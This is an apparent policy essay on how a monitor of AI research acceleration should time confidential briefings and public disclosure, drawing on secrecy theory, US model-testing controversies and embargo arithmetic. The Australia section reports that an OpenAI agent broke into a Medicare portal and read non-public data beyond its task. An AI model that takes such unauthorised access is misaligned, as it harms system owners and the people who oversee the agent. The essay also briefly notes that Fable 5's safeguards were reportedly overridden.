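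The experiment included ten such comparisons, and senders behaved as predicted in all ten. They told the truth more often when the theory predicted discipline, less often when it predicted subversion, and about as often as before when it predicted no change. The experiment therefore shows that senders were more truthful when the second recipient gave them a reason to be, not that people are generally more truthful in public.

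Recipients followed the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. They paid most attention to their own conflict with the sender and partly overlooked the other recipient. A regulator that made this mistake might dismiss a laboratory's public statement because the laboratory has a motive to mislead regulators, forgetting that investors will also hear the statement. The students' mistakes tended to disappear with practice, but a government may receive only one or two warnings of acceleration, so it may have little chance to learn.

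*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment* (2021), a later study by Drugov and co-authors, also found that communicating publicly made senders more honest, though much less than the theory predicts. They attribute part of the shortfall to complexity, since people reasoned fewer steps ahead when they had to think about two recipients at once. This suggests that a reporting rule would do more than an audience to keep a monitor honest, particularly if the audience doesn't know what the monitor stands to gain from other recipients.

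### What the public can claim

Even when a confidential warning is honest and its recipients believe it, everyone else may have to obey decisions they can't judge. Suppose a government receives a secret warning of AI acceleration. Without giving reasons, it orders two developers to stop training for three months and spends $2 billion of emergency funds on protecting hospitals and power companies. Shareholders lose money and taxpayers fund the protection, but neither group can tell whether the evidence justified the decision, or whether there was any evidence.

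In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases, which is that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a state that plans to attack a neighbour before the neighbour becomes too powerful. The state can't announce this policy, because the neighbour would strike first. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required that the basic principles of a just society be public, so that everyone accepts them and knows that the others do too, which is close to making them common knowledge.

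Taken literally, the test would rule out some policies that most people accept but that work only if their targets don't know the details. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the legal philosopher David Luban examines this problem and considers applying the test instead to the policy of keeping certain things secret. For example, police can announce that they use unmarked cars without saying where the cars are.

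Kant's test is a thought experiment, and officials who carry it out alone may always find that the public would agree with them. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson proposes a stricter test, under which a government may keep a policy secret only if the public can actually judge the decision to keep it secret. Citizens or their representatives must be able to debate whether this sort of secret is justified, even if they can't see the secret.

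Three policies that a government might follow after a secret warning come out differently:

| Policy | Would announcing the policy defeat it? | What Thompson's test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Spend emergency funds on protecting hospitals | No | Legislators decide in advance how much, and who checks |
| Order developers to slow down without publishing the evidence | Not entirely, though some might hide data or hurry | Legislators set a time limit, and developers can challenge the order |
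| Tell domestic developers first so that they can get ahead | Yes, because rivals would race as soon as they heard of it | Nothing, because it has already failed |

To satisfy Thompson, a legislature could pass a law before any warning exists. The law might let the government act on confidential evidence for 30 days, require it to show the evidence to a committee within a week, and give any restricted company enough of the reasons to argue its case before a judge. Debating the law this early would reveal nothing about whether AI is accelerating, while a debate held after a briefing could give the secret away.

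Restricting a company raises a harder problem than spending money, because the company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. But the department did cite a reason Anthropic could dispute, which was that people could reportedly override the model's safeguards. A developer that had to stop because of a secret estimate of the whole industry's pace might not know which claim to dispute.

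A legislative committee is also a limited safeguard if its members can't discuss what they learn. When Senator Warner spoke about Mythos anyway, nobody could publish the details that would have corrected the story. To address this, the law could require a short public summary with every secret report. But even a good national law gives no say to citizens of countries that the monitor left out.

### The case for closed doors

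In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers separates two things that publicity is supposed to do. It should make speakers give reasons that survive questioning, and reasons that the public at large could accept. In a closed meeting, participants can speak more frankly, admit doubts and change their minds, but they may settle for reasons that suit only those present. In front of a mass audience, they are tempted to flatter or frighten people instead of reasoning with them.

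Evidence of acceleration needs frank questioning. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, but called the estimate uncertain. Staff who think the figure is wrong should be able to say so without the press reporting it. But if only laboratory staff and security officials attend a closed meeting, nobody may ask what the evidence means for people whose jobs are at risk.

David Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) models negotiations in which constituents aren't sure whose side their representative is on. If the talks are public, each representative can take a hard line to prove loyalty, which makes the talks more likely to fail. Behind closed doors, representatives gain nothing by taking a hard line, so compromise is easier, but constituents lose a way of controlling their representative.

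Stasavage's argument applies well to talks about a joint slowdown, but less well to the warning that leads to them. An American or Chinese negotiator who openly agreed to slow down their own country's laboratories could look weak at home, which is a reason to keep the talks private. The warning can still be public. A jury hears evidence and announces its verdict in open court but deliberates in private. Governments could likewise negotiate in private after the monitor had published its estimate, then announce the agreement and their reasons for it.

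### Whether warnings cause panic

Officials sometimes keep dangers secret because they fear that people will panic. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), Lee Clarke summarised decades of sociological research on disasters and concluded that people seldom panic and more often help one another.

People who receive a warning may do more than officials want. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, which applied to a few thousand people. About 144,000 people left, according to a survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They left in a fairly orderly way, after several days of confused and conflicting official statements. Their response is a reason to explain warnings clearly, but only a weak reason to withhold them.

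Financial panic is a more serious worry. In September 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, before the official announcement. Depositors queued for days to withdraw their money, until the government guaranteed their deposits. Each had good reason to hurry, because those at the back of the queue might have got nothing. Investors could rush to sell shares for the same reason after a warning of acceleration. But the run followed a leak from a confidential process, so secrecy didn't prevent it. Announcing a guarantee together with the news might have prevented it.

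None of these events closely resembles a warning of AI acceleration, which would give people no place to evacuate and no deposits to withdraw. This evidence might justify a monitor's request for a few days to prepare banks and markets, but it provides little basis for keeping the public uninformed for months.

### Secrecy in US model testing

In 2026 the US government made much of its AI model testing secret. The tests mainly covered hacking and other security risks, not acceleration, but the offices that run them might one day hold evidence of it.

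On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, later cited unnamed people who said officials had told CAISI, the department's testing unit, to remove the announcement while the White House finished an executive order on AI.

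President Trump signed that order on 2 June. The following week, Hindustan Times reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. This report also relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that numerous agencies were contributing and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans, but she didn't explain the halt.

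CAISI kept testing models in private, according to two unnamed sources quoted by Transformer. By July, system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. Outsiders couldn't tell whether CAISI had found nothing or someone had decided not to mention its findings.

The unit, now called CAISSI, had still not resumed publication in November. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader and, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the new arrangement could lead the unit to change or play down findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and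 without published reports it would be hard to notice if findings had been changed or played down.

### The testing framework

The June order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that models qualify based on a classified benchmark. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. It left the details to a voluntary framework, which the administration completed around the start of August.

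The White House had no plans to publish its AI framework, according to three unnamed sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials went over it with selected companies on 4 August, and those not invited didn't learn what it contained. A White House spokesperson later defended this openly, saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

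On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, without legislation or outside oversight. The government would reply that the framework is voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The June directive to Anthropic gives that criticism some support, since a developer that refused a voluntary review would know how quickly the government could restrict its model.

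In September, the two sides narrowed the request to four groups of documents. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of them, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official letter, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

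| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to laboratories naming "trusted partners" with early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

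The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. It lists no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearing house for security flaws, although the nonprofit had asked for them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

The government's position seems to have changed between September and October. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported in September that the benchmarking was classified but the framework wasn't, which fits the spokesperson's remark. But in October the government claimed a national-security exemption that covers only classified records. Either officials classified the framework after completing it, or the earlier accounts were wrong about at least part of it.

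Thompson's test gives different results for these secrets. The June order said openly that the benchmark would be classified, so anyone could object. Secrecy also has a plausible purpose there, since publishing the benchmark might help developers tune a model to avoid review or show attackers which skills the government fears most. The decision to silence CAISI can't be defended on either ground, because nobody in government announced it or gave a reason on the record. The public knows of it only because people talked to reporters. In August, Congress started asking why the reports had stopped.

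The framework lies between the two. The government listed what it was withholding and why only after a lawsuit, though a judge can review those reasons. Some are plausible, such as the concern that foreign spies might target a company if they knew it had early access to a model that was good at hacking. The refusal to disclose the legal basis is harder to defend. Lawyers may need privacy to give frank advice on a draft, but the government could name the law it relies on without releasing the draft.

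Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. No public evidence establishes that officials have used the framework this way, but even an honest administration can't prove that it hasn't without releasing the records it has withheld.

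Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that, as a compromise, officials keep the benchmark classified but publish a simpler test, based on computing power or capability, that developers can use to see whether they face a review. A monitor of AI acceleration could divide its information similarly. It could publish the level of acceleration at which it will warn governments, who will receive the warning and how long it may stay secret, while keeping the laboratories' data confidential. If someone then ordered the monitor to stay silent, it would have to break a public promise to comply, and outsiders could hold it to the published rule.

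## Briefing first and publishing later

A monitor that has published its rule can give some governments and laboratories a short head start and still tell everyone else soon afterwards. The steps, in order, are:

1. Announce the reporting rule before there is anything to report.
2. Ask a few people to check the finding in confidence, for errors and for details that could help attackers or rivals.
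3. Brief all the chosen recipients at once, under an embargo with a fixed end.
4. Publish the conclusion and its uncertainty, and withhold only what would help someone misuse it.
5. Publish who heard the finding early, and when.
6. From the first briefing on, keep a text ready in case of a leak.

Other fields have used most of these steps, usually one or two at a time.

### A threshold fixed in advance

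If a monitor announces its warning rule before the evidence comes in, recipients have less reason to suspect that politics or a laboratory's objections influenced the warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, has a rule to issue a notice when an asteroid more than ten metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The network issued its notice on 29 January 2025, after the estimated chance that the asteroid would hit Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to almost zero within a week.

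The estimate rose at first because new observations narrowed the range of possible paths while Earth was still inside it. If Earth takes up one hundredth of the range and better data cut the range to a third, the estimated chance of impact triples, unless the narrower range misses Earth.

A notice issued at a 1% chance of impact will prove unnecessary about 99 times in 100. Astronomers can accept that because the notice leads to more observations and some planning, which take few resources. A monitor of AI acceleration could also match its requests to its confidence, asking laboratories to share more data at one threshold and to slow down only at a higher one.

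The rule would be harder to write for AI. NASA and the European Space Agency separately calculated the asteroid's path from public observations, and their highest estimates were close. Most data on AI research are private, and people disagree about what to count. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, and the top of its interval was 2.8. A rule that required a warning above two would have triggered one if it used the top of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate. The monitor therefore has to specify the measure, who calculates it and how much confidence is required. Outsiders should worry if the monitor changes any of these as the figure nears the threshold, or if its estimate stays just below the threshold for months.

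### Checking the finding and briefing everyone at once

The confidential check comes next because a monitor can correct a mistake more easily while only a few people have seen it. After a false public warning, governments would be slower to act on the next one. Two or three statisticians could test whether something other than AI, such as more computing power, explains the speed-up, and a security specialist could mark passages that reveal how a laboratory trains its models. The laboratory that supplied the data should be able to point out factual errors but not rewrite the conclusion. A limit of, say, five working days prevents a long delay. The check is failing if reviewers ask for softer wording without identifying an error, or if the deadline passes and nobody can say what is still in doubt.

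The monitor should then brief all recipients on the same day. A laboratory briefed a week before its rivals could use that week to get ahead, and a government briefed last would trust the monitor less.

Chip makers did not follow this rule when they learned of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let one program read another's data on most of the world's computers. A Google researcher reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Google normally publishes such findings after 90 days, but it agreed to wait, and the companies settled on 9 January 2018 as the publication date. But programmers work on the Linux operating system in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusual change. On 2 January the news site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips. The companies announced the details the next day, six days early.

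The seven months of secrecy gave the largest companies time to prepare fixes, though Intel had to withdraw some early updates because they made computers restart. Others had almost no time. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. US cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws from the news. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that advises on software flaws, had heard nothing either. It at first told people to replace their processors, but soon advised them to install updates instead.

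An embargo is hard to keep as planned when outsiders notice preparations, journalists start asking questions or recipients want more time. Extra time can make sense for a software flaw if the fix isn't ready. Acceleration has no such fix, so a monitor has much less reason to extend the embargo.

### Sixty recipients and seven days

Suppose a monitor briefs two people in each of 24 governments and six laboratories, which makes 60, and plans to publish seven days later. With the 2% monthly leak rate from the earlier examples, the chance that the news gets out early is

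1 − 0.98^(60 × 7/30) = 1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 25%

If the monitor wanted six months of secrecy instead, the exponent would be 360, and the chance of keeping the secret would be less than one in a thousand.

| Length of embargo | Chance of a leak, 60 people | Chance of a leak, 120 people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 11% | 22% |
| 7 days | 25% | 43% |
| 14 days | 43% | 68% |
| 30 days | 70% | 91% |
| 6 months | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

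The last column applies if each recipient tells one colleague, which is likely when a minister needs advice. The monitor can ask recipients to name that colleague beforehand, so it knows how many people it is briefing.

Whether a 25% risk is acceptable depends on what recipients can do with the week. In the earlier leak example, immediate publication was worth 8, and a leak was worth 6 if the monitor could respond at once with its own text. An embargo that holds is worth 8 plus *b*, the value of the head start. The embargo is better than immediate publication when

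0.754 × (8 + b) + 0.246 × 6 > 8

so *b* has to be more than about 0.65. If the monitor has no text ready, a leak is worth only 3, and *b* has to be more than about 1.6. Preparing a text in advance therefore makes a short embargo much easier to justify.

A prepared text may be unusable when a leak happens because it no longer matches the evidence or because the only person allowed to approve it cannot be reached. The monitor can find such problems by rehearsing a leak before it briefs anyone.

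The leak rate is still a guess, but news of the Treasury's meeting with bankers about Mythos got out within two days. If each of 60 recipients had a 10% chance of leaking in a month, a seven-day embargo would fail 77% of the time and a one-day embargo 19% of the time. One day might be enough time for governments to prepare a statement, but not much else.

### What to publish and what to hold back

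The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, keep their most alarming scenarios confidential. In their Early Warning Exercise, they normally brief finance ministers and central bank governors twice a year on unlikely events that would do great damage. The IMF publishes its main economic forecasts at the same meetings. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked for the exercise in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and the first full one took place in October 2009.

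About 25 officials sit on the IMF's ministerial committee, and together they represent all of its roughly 190 member countries. A monitor that copied this arrangement could reach almost every government by briefing a small group. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking per month, the chance that at least one of the 25 would leak within a week is 11%, though the officials would still have to inform the other countries they represent.

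The exercise has outlasted the crisis that led to it. The two bodies don't publish the scenarios, so outsiders can't easily check how many came true or whether ministers acted on them.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published their warning instead. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) predicted that advanced AI would transform both cyber attack and defence, and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It urged organisations to install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse their response to a breach. But it named no model, gave no probability and did not describe the evidence that had persuaded the agency heads.

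According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials told reporters that the urgency was partly due to Chinese and Japanese models, which had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. The official text did not mention this.

The warning was useful even to people who doubted the forecast, because most of the advice was sound practice anyway. It also reached organisations that no confidential briefing would have included. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told CNN in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (2026) that small and medium-sized businesses were more exposed than large ones. It is hard to tell how many of them acted on the advice. It is also hard to tell whether the forecast was right, because the agencies didn't define what would happen within months.

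A monitor of acceleration can avoid this problem by publishing its estimate, the interval around it and the result that would prove it wrong. It can leave out training methods and details of unreleased models. It has withheld too much if briefed officials are acting on a figure that the public version lacks. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, left out the central estimate that METR saw.

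### The cost of delay in Australia

A 2026 case shows what can go wrong when a laboratory has no fixed deadline for telling a government. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending in Australia broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates below are in Australian time, which puts the access on 19 June, though some other reports give 18 June.

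| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
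| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. The company was responsible for most of the delay, but the government's procedures added to it. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at the message for nearly 36 hours. A monitor should therefore agree on a named contact with each recipient beforehand and treat a day without a reply as a failed briefing.

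The two sides also had no agreed publication date. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The agency's security chief replied that he would ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement, which would have given each side a veto. If an embargo has a fixed end date, recipients know from the start that they can't block publication.

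The emails also support publishing a list of who knew what and when. A day after that exchange, the minister's office suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials who expect such questions have a reason to tell the right people promptly. Outsiders can also use a published list to check for suspicious share trades, and an excluded government can see who else was left out. Requests to stay off the list, or rumours about a recipient who isn't on it, are signs that it is no longer accurate.

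The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay still damaged trust in the company. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At the October hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

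The Medicare breach had already happened, OpenAI could describe it exactly, and the agency could remove the danger by switching off one website. A warning of acceleration is a forecast that may be wrong, and a government that receives one has nothing comparable to switch off, so it gains less from each day of notice. But if the forecast is right, delay also has a downside, because a laboratory working at 1.9 times its old pace would do about six months' worth of research in the 97 days that passed between the breach and the public announcement.

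### Proposals for reporting dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), written well before the Medicare breach, proposed a regular route for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to the US government. It drew on interviews with 66 experts and adapted the practice of reporting software flaws privately before publishing them. A finder, such as a laboratory or METR, would report a capability to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would pass serious cases to defenders who could respond, including agencies, AI companies and firms that rent out computing power.

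Briefing first was meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public heard. O'Brien and colleagues argued that this could work only if hostile actors didn't know about the capability or couldn't get hold of a model that had it. They also found several obstacles. Companies feared that the government would leak their secrets, and finders without a trusted way to report might publish too early. No agency was clearly responsible for the risks from autonomous models, so a report about them could reach the coordinator and go no further.

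That last gap matters most for acceleration. A coordinator who learns that a model can find flaws in power stations can call the agency that protects them, but there is no obvious agency to call about research moving twice as fast. The scheme was also designed for capabilities, not trends, and it set no deadline for informing the public.

The scheme was meant to build on a system that included President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report some test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The voluntary testing framework of 2026 and its clearing house for security flaws partly overlap with the order, mostly on hacking and other security risks.

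Several bills would go further. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes one from June 2026 that explicitly covers evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. Developers would have seven days to report such a discovery to the Commerce Department. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders. Developers could send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which might have shortened OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case. But the seven days start with a discovery, and if acceleration is gradual, there may be no clear date of discovery.

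The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced by two House members in August, is closer to what a monitor of acceleration would need. It would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to track how well AI systems do AI research, and let it ask developers for internal figures, such as estimates of how much work is completed without human review. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* notes that participation in the evaluations would stay voluntary. A laboratory with something to hide could therefore decline. Even if every laboratory took part, the public might learn little, because officials had already told the unit to stop publishing its assessments.

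The bill was partly a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help build ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the employees' argument and responded with 23 policy recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). In October, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

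*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI by early December, all of which would create a new Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. It also reported that the White House task force had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors could become well-informed monitors, but only if their contracts let them report their findings to someone other than the laboratory that pays them.

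### What current laws require

No major AI law now in force appears to require a laboratory to report how much of its research is done by AI, or how quickly that research is speeding up. A selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), dated 3 August, listed only one enacted US federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, as the law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A laboratory might mention automated research in a summary if it thought the automation made a model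 harder to control, but the law doesn't require it to report a measure of acceleration.

The European Union comes closest. Its code of practice for the most capable models lists the ability to automate AI research among the things developers must consider when they look for large-scale risks. Developers that sign the code send their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. However, each assessment covers a particular model headed for the European market, so a laboratory could use an unreleased model to speed up its research long before it had to submit an assessment.

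The most relevant duty to disclose publicly may come from securities law, which requires a company selling shares to tell investors about facts that matter to the value of its business. In November, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had met the doubling threshold. But this duty is meant to protect investors. It covers only companies that are listed or about to be, and it doesn't require them to send governments the underlying data.

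Australia's government intends to introduce a law in 2027 that would make companies report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their models. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, though it has not published the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Notification was voluntary at the time of the breach, as OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. As described, the planned duty would not cover a laboratory whose models behaved well but whose research was getting faster.

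A monitor that wants laboratories to report acceleration therefore has to rely mostly on agreements with them. Those agreements should settle the right to publish before the laboratory hands over any data, because the monitor has little bargaining power afterwards.

### When to publish at once, or not at all

A head start helps only if recipients can use it. If the only possible response is a law that takes a year to pass, seven days make no difference, and the monitor might as well publish at once. It should also publish at once if the main facts are already circulating, because an embargo would then prevent the people best placed to correct mistakes from speaking publicly.

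The head start does harm if the briefed laboratories use the week to start larger training runs. In that case *b* is negative, and the embargo is not justified at any leak rate. The monitor could still brief governments early and leave the laboratories out.

A government might also stop the monitor from publishing once it has heard the finding. If the head start is worth 1, then with 60 recipients, a seven-day embargo and a prepared text, briefing first is worth about 8.26 on average, compared with 8 for immediate publication. If being silenced would leave the monitor with an outcome worth only 3, a 5% chance of that happening cancels the advantage. An institute inside a government might reasonably put the risk higher than 5% after what happened to CAISI in June, while an independent monitor with a signed right to publish could put it lower.

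Briefing without publication makes sense when the conclusion can't be separated from the dangerous details. For example, if the finding is that one cheap change to training lets models improve their successors much faster, other developers could learn where to look even from a careful summary. Suppose publication is therefore worth only 5, while a briefing that stays secret is still worth 10 and one that leaks is worth 3. The monitor then does better not to publish as long as the chance of a leak is below 71%. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking each month, the monitor could brief up to ten people and stay below that threshold for six months. With 60 recipients, a leak in that time would be almost certain, so publishing would be better despite its lower value.

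Briefing ten people is enough only if they can act without persuading investors or legislators who haven't seen the evidence. To pass Thompson's test, the secrecy would also need a legal basis and a time limit. The monitor could set a date to review the decision, with publication to follow unless the danger remains.
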